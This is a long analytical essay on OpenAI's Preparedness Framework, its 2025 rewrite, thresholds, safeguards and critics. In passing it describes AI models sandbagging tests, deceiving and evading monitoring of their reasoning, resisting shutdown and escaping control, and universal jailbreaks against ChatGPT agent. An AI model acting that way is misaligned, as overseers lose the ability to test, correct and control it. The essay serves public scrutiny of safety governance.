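# OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: the case for it, the criticism of its 2025 revision, and whether OpenAI has kept to it

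## What the Preparedness Framework is and why OpenAI adopted it

The Preparedness Framework is the procedure by which OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, decides whether an AI model is too dangerous to release or to develop further. OpenAI published a first version, the beta, on 18 December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. Version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only risks of "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The standard example is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Other parts of OpenAI's safety work deal with biased answers and invented facts.

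The same AI skills can be used for good or harm. A model that can help a biologist fix a failed vaccine experiment may also help someone trying to grow a pathogen. Its developer can only find out how strong those skills are by testing it.

### Origins in 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI and other leading developers made voluntary commitments coordinated by the White House. They promised that insiders and outsiders would red-team their models, meaning attack them to find dangerous behaviour, with particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, and models that copy themselves. The companies also promised to publish reports on what their models could do. The commitments did not set a level of danger at which a company would hold a model back.

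Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It covered dangers on much the same scale as what OpenAI calls severe harm. A week later, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by the research group ARC Evals (now METR), set out the general idea. A developer states in advance which capabilities its present protections can handle and tests its models for anything beyond them. If the tests find such capabilities, it stops scaling up or releasing models until its protections are adequate. ARC Evals hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, because accurate tests would halt development only where danger appeared. The group did not intend such policies as a substitute for regulation.

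In October OpenAI announced a Preparedness team under Aleksander Mądry to write what it then called a Risk-Informed Development Policy. Its update that month for the UK AI Safety Summit used the name Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2023) avoided the phrase "responsible scaling" because better algorithms can make a model far more capable with no significant increase in scale. OpenAI and Microsoft already had a joint Deployment Safety Board that had reviewed GPT-4 before its release, but the board dealt only with releases, not with earlier decisions such as whether to train a model.

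### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) argues that safety from catastrophe requires "proactive, science-based determinations of when and how it is safe to proceed". OpenAI used "proactive" to mean developing the science before anyone needs it. Twelve days earlier, Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, had told a US Senate forum that the company wanted to move the debate from hypothetical scenarios to measurements.

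OpenAI measures each danger separately because capabilities grow unevenly. A model can become much better at hacking while barely improving at biology, and an overall score would hide the change. With separate measurements, a rise in any one danger is enough to trigger OpenAI's commitments. The company can also assign specialists to each subject and restrict one dangerous ability without limiting the whole model.

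Safeguards also take time to build, and a company cannot secure its computers against model theft in the week before launch. OpenAI therefore planned to forecast dangers as well as measure them. The beta gives an example in which the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting models and revises its projections. It now expects a model still in training to reach the highest danger level for cybersecurity within six months. Work on that model stops until adequate protections exist, even though the model has not yet shown the dangerous capability.

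OpenAI therefore concluded that release and development should depend on how dangerous its models proved in testing. It described a pause as a last resort, though a potentially necessary one. It opposed simply stopping partly because that would forgo benefits and partly because it would limit learning. Mądry argued that a developer learns how people actually misuse its systems by carefully releasing successively stronger ones. This position depends on the tests, because if they miss a danger, the rule would permit the same release that would have happened without it.

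OpenAI also separated testing from the decision to launch. In the beta version of the framework, the Preparedness team runs the tests, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board can reverse that decision. The advisers are not independent, because leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can decide without the group.

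### Tests find only what they look for

The main objection to all such policies concerns their tests. *Responsible scaling policy TLDR*, a short explanation of the ARC Evals approach, says a developer must assume that it can think of every major category of risk, devise tasks that give early warning of each, and get the model to make a genuine effort at them. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a dangerous model can pass. METR conceded at the outset that the science was very new and that the tests might not give reliable early warnings.

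OpenAI admitted in the beta that its list of dangers was almost certainly incomplete, and it gave the Preparedness team the task of looking for "unknown unknowns". As part of that search, OpenAI held a public contest, offering $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best descriptions of an unusual but plausible misuse. Winning entries included setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country and disrupting flights by radio. But roughly 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, which OpenAI was already tracking (and stopped tracking under the framework in 2025), so the contest turned up few unfamiliar dangers. Version 2 has no "unknown unknowns" workstream; OpenAI reviews its categories periodically, or when it learns something significant.

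OpenAI has a better reply for the dangers it does test. Under version 2, it treats any one test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Testers use the highest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If a model underperforms on purpose, OpenAI must either work around this or assume a cautious upper estimate of its abilities. How much margin to add above a lower bound is still a matter of judgement, and adding a margin doesn't help with dangers that nobody has thought to test.

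### The 2025 rewrite

OpenAI gave four reasons for version 2. The most important was that its models had so far been safe to release because they were not capable enough to cause severe harm, and it expected that to change soon. It would then need reliable safeguards, which take more planning than tests. It was also releasing improved models more often, which called for tests it could run quickly and repeatedly. More companies were building frontier models, so it saw more value in sharing its thinking. Finally, it had learned from a year of its own and other developers' experience.

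The new version replaces the beta's four danger levels with two. High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and requires safeguards before release. Critical capability opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and requires safeguards during development too. In biology, a High model gives meaningful help to a "novice", someone with basic relevant technical training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares that help with what 2021 tools could offer. A Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the full engineering of a biological threat with no human involved. OpenAI had not yet specified adequate safeguards for Critical models, and committed to halting further development of any such model until it had.

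The procedure runs as follows.

1. OpenAI determines whether the framework covers the release. It covers any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. That includes every frontier model meant for outside use, and agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only staff use them. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases.
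2. Every covered model goes through automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed beforehand, which indicates that the model may have reached a threshold.
3. Deeper studies check the automated results where necessary. They may involve probing by human experts, laboratory work or outside testers. The Safety Advisory Group can also ask for one after it has seen the automated results.
4. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, from which the group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The scores inform that judgement without dictating it.
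5. If the model has crossed one, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. It sets out the ways in which severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains.
6. The Safety Advisory Group considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase to which OpenAI attaches no number. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release. What competitors have already released enters into its assessment, and a separate clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to them.
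7. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, makes the decision.
8. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and can review decisions and demand reports. The power to reverse what leadership decided belongs to the board itself.

### An ordinary case: biology in 2025

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold in biology, which its reasoning model o3 had not yet reached. OpenAI did not think it acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough, so it had already put early versions of the new safeguards on o3 and other models. The board's committee had reviewed the plan. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025)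 that the worry was novices repeating what experts already know how to do. He added that stopping 99% of misuse would not be enough and that the safeguards needed to be close to perfect.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July. It could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for its user, and Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk.

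OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the account of testing and safeguards published with the agent's release, reports mixed test results. On 350 questions about virology laboratory problems, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all the models, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored highest of the models tested but below the median PhD scientist's 42%.

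Outside specialists saw more cause for concern. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search. The agent answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually gets wrong, so the gap alone is weak evidence. But its virologists also found that the agent could combine background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in one exchange. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests, and rated its average success at about 7.7 on a ten-point scale. They also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

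OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the High safeguards anyway, as the Safety Advisory Group recommended. Each recent model had improved only slightly on the one before, so a company waiting for a single decisive jump could cross the threshold in small steps without noticing. This was a sensible use of the lower-bound rule, and more cautious than was necessary based on the scores alone.

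OpenAI used several layers of safeguards. It trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to give no detailed, actionable help on research that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier screened all traffic for biology and passed what it caught to a slower reasoning model, which could block an answer. Staff could also ban accounts. On hard prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates, training alone produced a safe response 87.9% of the time. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set. Neither figure is close to perfect, and OpenAI's case rested on the layers working together. It also expected that an attacker would need weeks or months of questioning, which would give it time to notice.

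A universal jailbreak, a single technique that repeatedly defeats the safeguards, would invalidate much of that reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found seven that worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched them all. OpenAI accepted that more might emerge after release and set up a bounty programme to find them.

OpenAI also ran a trial in which people with no biosafety background answered quizzes on producing two dangerous agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. Average scores rose from 44.7% without it to 50.5% with it on abrin, a toxin, and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on anthrax. The trial could reliably detect only a large effect, so a modest benefit remains possible. Participants used the product with its protections on, so the result is better evidence about the safeguards than about the model's underlying ability.

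The system card includes the Safety Advisory Group's finding that the safeguards were sufficient, but no account of how leadership or the board's committee weighed the release. OpenAI covers security against theft in two short paragraphs, without going through the controls that version 2 requires at High. Outsiders can therefore follow the biology tests in some detail but have to take the last steps of the procedure largely on trust.

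OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, as High in biology in the same way. By August 2026 it was treating the new ChatGPT versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity. That same month, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

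## Choosing which dangers to track, and the categories dropped in 2025

OpenAI tests its models only for the dangers on its list, so the rest of the procedure depends on what the list contains. The beta had four entries: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI described them as the minimum set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Version 2 has three Tracked Categories, which OpenAI measures for every covered release. It also has Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without giving them their own thresholds for blocking a release.

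| Danger in the beta | Place in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked Category |
| Biological and chemical threats | Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Research Category |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |
| Model autonomy: AI research | Tracked Category, as AI Self-improvement |
| Model autonomy: surviving and copying itself | Research Category, as Autonomous Replication and Adaptation |
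| Model autonomy: long tasks without human direction | Research Category, as Long-range Autonomy |

Version 2 keeps parts of the old persuasion category under other names. The beta counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) as persuasion. Version 2 puts deception under a new Research Category called Undermining Safeguards, and social engineering under Long-range Autonomy. But OpenAI completely dropped the measurement of how far a model can change what people believe and do.

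The nuclear change caused little argument. OpenAI pointed out that the expertise needed to build a working bomb is classified, so a private company cannot fully study the danger, and that a builder would also need fissile material and special equipment. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse requests for help building one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a long and mostly hostile review, because he considers biology by far the biggest of the four threats.

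### The five criteria

Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria, which draw partly on a similar framework by Meta:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable chain of causes from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm is large enough to count as severe harm under the framework.
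- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with those people, using the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can prevent it.

To explain why it removed categories, OpenAI wrote only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that its threat models for autonomous replication were not mature enough. It did not say how it judged the removed categories against each criterion.

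### Does persuasion fail them?

Persuasion looks plausible at the levels OpenAI described in 2023. A High model would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, which OpenAI called a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets. Persuasion on this scale would also be net new because, although propaganda has long existed, nobody in 2021 could give every voter a skilled personal advocate at almost no cost.

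Persuasion's severity is more doubtful, because a manipulated election would kill thousands of people only if it led to something like a war. OpenAI's explanation relies on this point, citing the framework's "specific definition of severe harms". But the beta framework included persuasion under nearly the same definition, which referred to "many individuals" instead of thousands. OpenAI also tracks self-improvement, which is dangerous mainly because of what much stronger models might do later. If indirect harm is enough reason to track self-improvement, it should be enough reason to track persuasion at the Critical level.

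The danger from persuasion is hard to measure. Researchers can measure how far a conversation shifts an opinion, but nobody has shown that this predicts the chance of a catastrophe. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Fortune, thought persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and a less clearly defined danger than weapons or hacking, so usage rules seemed a reasonable way to deal with it (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

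The only technical ground Mowshowitz could find for excluding persuasion was the last criterion, "instantaneous or irremediable". Persuading a country takes time, and opponents can respond. Mowshowitz granted that a harm people can repair after it starts is a good candidate for exclusion. But people who have been persuaded may not want to repair it, and a Critical model could presumably convince its users that it was not Critical.

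OpenAI therefore has a fair case under the criteria for leaving out ordinary political persuasion, but a weak case for leaving out persuasion at the level the beta framework rated Critical. The criteria don't justify excluding persuasion from the Research Categories, which OpenAI created for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm". OpenAI has not argued that persuasion could not contribute to such harm.

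OpenAI argued instead that other measures suit the problem better. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lists restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into covert influence operations. The company also believes that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and gave as examples its work with C2PA, an industry group that develops labels showing where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. Such labels may help with faked video, but they offer little protection against manipulation by a chatbot that the user already knows is a chatbot.

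Several specialists told Goldman and Kahn that the removal was a mistake. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, said persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, and to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, objected that models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern in which companies downgrade a risk just as their systems approach it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who was more neutral, thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Radsch's concern is serious, but most of the harms it covers are not severe enough to meet the framework's threshold. Bogen's concern can be checked against later evidence.

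### What the 2026 experiments found

Models did become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, without knowing which, for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something neutral.

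AI moved opinions roughly 13 points more than the control conversation did. Randomly chosen people managed 4.7, professional canvassers 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, managed 8.3 after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research. After another eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

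The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so someone using AI to spread falsehoods might lose little persuasiveness.

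In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21p over the control group, and canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for that charity increased it by about 7p.

These models, which include OpenAI's GPT-5.4, are past Medium on the beta's scale, which OpenAI defined as the persuasiveness of typical human writing or of a conversation with a typical person. It is unclear whether they reach High, because nobody has a test for a "country-wide change agent". The beta barred the release of any model whose risk remained High after safeguards, so OpenAI would have had to settle the question before release.

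When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could not detect a remaining effect from the humans or any effect on a new donation.

Outside a paid study, people also have to be willing to listen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The open conversation moved them by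 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. The covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, so the small effect may reflect few opportunities as much as weak arguments. But a company or government that secretly slanted a chatbot would probably face the same constraint.

Campaign experience points the same way. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in the 2026 US midterms whose AI text messages drew replies from only 1.7% of targeted voters. Tadepalli also argues that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. That is weak evidence, because many other factors affect election results.

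Some evidence also supports OpenAI's view that the harm is remediable and that ordinary safeguards can deal with it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them.

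This evidence suggests that mass political persuasion is a slower and more repairable danger than critics feared in 2025. It is much less informative about severe harm, because neither Hackenburg's team nor Velez's measured anything on that scale. The costliest act either team asked for was giving away up to £1. Neither team tested the beta's Critical case, in which a model gets someone to act against their own interest. Average effects on thousands of strangers are a poor guide to that danger, because a model might need to persuade only one well-placed person to get a secret or a password.

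### Autonomous replication and the problem of measurement

OpenAI defines Autonomous Replication and Adaptation as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, all without using a capability that OpenAI tracks in another category. The last condition matters most, because OpenAI would count the danger from a model that spread by hacking under cybersecurity. That leaves only models that cause a catastrophe without hacking or biological weapons, and it is hard to describe a convincing way for a model to do that.

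That is why the category does poorly on plausibility and therefore on measurability, since a test cannot track a route to harm that nobody has worked out. Tests of the component skills do exist. Mowshowitz cited RepliBench, a benchmark published around the same time as version 2, as a sign that models were already close to replicating themselves. The other criteria are easier to meet. Severity is part of the category's definition, and the danger is new because no software in 2021 could fund itself and adapt to attempts to remove it. The danger could also be irremediable. OpenAI warned in the beta that such a model would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

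For that reason, the beta rated the ability to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" as Critical, which barred further development. In version 2, OpenAI's listed response is to make replication a Tracked Category, so a model could gain the ability before OpenAI had set a threshold for it. Part of the old rule arguably remains, because Mowshowitz notes that a model able to break out through OpenAI's security would still raise concern under the cybersecurity category.

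Mowshowitz objects more generally that OpenAI now defends only against dangers it can lay out in detail, and thinks this approach is doomed. A danger may go untracked just because it is hard to measure. OpenAI can reply that its Research Categories exist for such dangers. It promises to develop threat models and tests for these categories, to send periodic reviews to the Safety Advisory Group, and to publish summaries "where feasible". Some of the categories also have practical consequences. For example, if a model is High in a Tracked Category and tends to undermine safeguards, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would hold up anyway.

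This reply works for capabilities that make another danger worse, but less well for replication, where OpenAI has set neither a deadline nor a provisional threshold. A threshold that nobody can test would not stop a release, but OpenAI could have done what it did in 2023, when it set thresholds that it openly called speculative and planned to refine.

### Manipulation and loss of control in the 2026 framework

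Both subjects returned in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules. It covers cyber offence, weapons, "harmful manipulation" and "loss of control". Its threshold for harm is also much lower than version 2's, and a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage meets it.

Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting human behaviour, for instance through influence operations or election interference. That is narrower than the beta's category, which covered anything that convinces people to change their beliefs or act on them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. OpenAI sets tiers for the other three risks but not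 for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor use after release. The beta had four levels of persuasion and required tests before release.

For loss of control, OpenAI sets three tiers:

| Tier | Ability | Deception and evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but falls short of experts | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
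| 2 | Broadly matches an expert on long, complex work | Reliably evades many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out escape from human control |

OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement. They combine autonomy with deception, which the beta had put under persuasion. In the beta a Critical rating stopped development, whereas with these tiers OpenAI considers the tier along with its safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The tiers do not name self-replication, which was enough by itself for a Critical rating in 2023. The closest item is an example under Tier 3, a model that can gather resources and expand while people are actively trying to stop it.

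## Deciding whether a model may be released, and the clause on competitors

When tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, OpenAI may still release it if the safeguards are good enough. The beta and version 2 define "good enough" differently.

| | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Risk must be Medium or lower after mitigation | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from a High model |
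| Further development | Risk must be High or lower after mitigation | OpenAI halts work on a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it must then apply |
| Checking the safeguards | Run the danger tests again on the protected model | Test each safeguard separately |

Under both versions, OpenAI can release a model that would be dangerous without safeguards. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk", but they did not add that this limit applied to the risk left after mitigation. OpenAI (2025) had restated the full rule that February, two months before replacing it. Mowshowitz described version 2 as a large retreat from earlier commitments, but he did not think the new release rule changed much in practice, because under both versions OpenAI would respond to a High model by adding safeguards.

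### How much protection is enough

In its change log, OpenAI justifies the new rule by calling the old way of checking safeguards a "flawed approach". It doesn't identify the flaw, but Zach Stein-Perlman explains it in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons will usually refuse the test questions too, so it gets a reassuring score even though an attacker with a working jailbreak can use its full ability. The beta instructed testers to look for the "worst known case", but didn't specify how hard to attack the safeguards.

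Under version 2, OpenAI decides how to measure each safeguard and what result counts as a pass. It might measure refusals by how often expert attackers succeed with a given amount of time and money, monitoring by how much misuse the monitors catch, and restricted access by whether a banned user can get back in. Testing each safeguard this way is better than asking a protected model the same questions again.

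OpenAI no longer describes how much risk may remain when it releases a model. In the beta framework, a Medium rating in biology meant that a model helped existing experts create a known threat, which gave readers some idea of the risk OpenAI would accept. OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work. It publishes no pass marks in the framework and says its example safeguards are not a definitive checklist. Stein-Perlman objects that "sufficiently minimizing" the risk would be the right rule for any dangerous model, so readers learn almost nothing from the phrase. In its announcement of version 2, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI nevertheless advertised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means.

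OpenAI has some excuse for not stating a probability, since nobody can calculate the yearly chance of a biological attack, and a made-up number would be worse than none. It could still have promised something that outsiders can check, such as a minimum number of hours that a team of experts must spend looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one.

The beta had a single sentence on models that cause harm on their own initiative, including inside OpenAI before any release. Version 2 covers this in much more detail. OpenAI can now argue that a model is unable to work autonomously, has good values, follows instructions, is under effective monitoring, or lacks the access it would need. One of these arguments can be enough for a given route to harm. Stein-Perlman welcomed the new attention to internal use but distrusted the arguments that a model has good values or follows instructions,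 because OpenAI would support them largely with the model's behaviour in tests and past use. A model that took a catastrophic action only very rarely could pass all such tests.

OpenAI clearly requires these protections only for models that are High in cybersecurity. For models that are High in self-improvement, it lists only security controls. Mowshowitz found it strange that a model could be High in self-improvement or biology without having to undergo the checks for misalignment. OpenAI might also require the protections for a model that can work alone for long periods, but it calls this only a "potential response".

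### Thresholds that moved

OpenAI also changed some of the definitions that determine when a safeguard is necessary. Under the beta, a model was Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and build zero-day exploits (attacks through software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) at every level of severity, without human help, "across all software projects". Version 2 changed the quoted phrase to "in many hardened real-world critical systems". Under both versions, a model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

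The new wording is stricter on OpenAI. Under a literal reading of the old wording, one program that a model couldn't break would have kept it below the threshold, and nobody could test a model on all software. Mowshowitz considered the cybersecurity thresholds essentially unchanged, and Stein-Perlman still thought Critical sounded extremely high. OpenAI can also argue over what counts as "many".

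Some of the biology limits became looser, although Mowshowitz welcomed the new definitions as stronger. The beta rated a model Critical if it enabled anyone, trained or not, to create a known threat. Version 2 rates the same model only High, so OpenAI can keep developing it without the protections that Critical requires. The beta also rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop any new threat, while version 2 has a threshold only for highly dangerous new threats.

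The biggest change is to the self-improvement threshold. The beta's Critical level included a model that could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of computing. Version 2 requires either a "superhuman" research scientist or a speed-up in which OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The speed-up must last for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, and Mowshowitz estimated that probably at least four generations would pass before the company could confirm it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator, so it is only a backstop. The "superhuman" test is also harder to meet than the beta's, because a model could automate research long before it became better at research than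 any human.

### Promises that OpenAI narrowed or dropped

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, and it can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. In the beta, OpenAI promised to test versions it had fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Before the revision, Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, praised this in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* as the strongest such commitment by any AI company, though he doubted that OpenAI was keeping it. He argued that companies underestimate their models if they never find out how far someone could push a dangerous ability. A commenter whose team had helped start this kind of testing in 2022 recalled warning that it would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it.

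Version 2 bases the tests on the access that attackers will have, and gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can retrain it.) In posts on X that Goldman and Kahn reported, Adler responded that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but said he was glad of the update overall. "Quietly" is fair, because the relevant entry of the twelve in OpenAI's change log mentions only "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities.

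OpenAI reasons that tests should approximate what an attacker could get out of the particular release. Someone using ChatGPT can't retrain the model behind it. If OpenAI later offers fine-tuning to customers, it must consider whether its earlier reports still apply. The reasoning makes sense for ordinary misuse but less sense for theft, because a thief who took the weights could fine-tune them. Testing fine-tuned versions can also give early warning of what users may later achieve with better prompts.

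OpenAI did use the method when it prepared to release the weights of its model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in order to estimate the worst that others could do with it. METR (2025) reviewed the method and sent 17 recommendations to the researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days.

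The beta also required OpenAI to retest a model during training whenever its effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, had more than doubled, and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Under version 2, OpenAI picks a checkpoint to test during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. One argument for the change is that newer reasoning methods can improve a model without as much training, and a compute count may miss the improvement. But OpenAI could have kept the old rule and added a trigger for such improvements. The protections for Critical models apply during development, so they depend on testing at the right time.

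In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI promised that independent outsiders would audit its test results and mitigations, at intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group or on request. Under the 2025 revision, it will bring in outside testers if it decides that a release warrants them and if they are "available and feasible". Stein-Perlman called the new commitment weaker but more honest because, in his view, OpenAI had ignored the earlier one.

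Safety drills, which the beta called for at least once a year, became a low priority. OpenAI said it preferred continuous red-teaming as more durable. But red-teamers attack a model's safeguards, while the drills let OpenAI's staff practice handling a fast-moving emergency under commercial pressure.

### Does the text bind OpenAI?

OpenAI's leadership can still decide without the Safety Advisory Group, as it could under the beta. In the beta, OpenAI also promised some smaller checks: leadership would consult the board about the group's membership, and the board would get a monthly report and receive documents without having to ask. Version 2 drops these promises, though the board's Safety and Security Committee can still demand reports. OpenAI has added a promise to investigate staff reports that it had broken the policy.

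Staff can only report a breach if they know what the company promised. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, one former employee said that safety procedures had been so siloed that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept its promises. That account describes the period before version 2, which lets employees request a summary of test results and of the group's recommendation.

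Leadership also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, so Mowshowitz expects that in a conflict it could rewrite the rules and carry on. He credits OpenAI with being clear that the document commits it to nothing. That is too generous, because OpenAI writes in it of "meeting our commitments" and asks the public to trust that it will meet them.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined the wording more systematically in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. Their method comes from the study of how objects and technologies make some actions easier than others. They sorted the framework's provisions by whether each one allows, encourages, discourages, requests, demands or refuses an action by leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. Only provisions that demand or refuse an action are strict, because nobody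 can work around them. They also compared OpenAI's list of dangers with the 24 categories in a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT.

Coggins and colleagues concluded that OpenAI requests tests in a small minority of risk areas and requires none, that it encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities, and that it allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones. The first finding is partly due to the framework's scope, which covers only catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that OpenAI also tested o3 outside the framework for bias, invented facts and much else. They base the second finding on OpenAI's decision to delete the word "medium", but the framework's beta version had openly permitted release at that level.

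The third result is sound, although one argument for it is out of date. That argument, which cites an announcement from May 2024, is that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helps lead the board committee that oversees his own decisions. According to Obsolete, OpenAI said in September 2024 that Altman was no longer a member and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, would be the chair.

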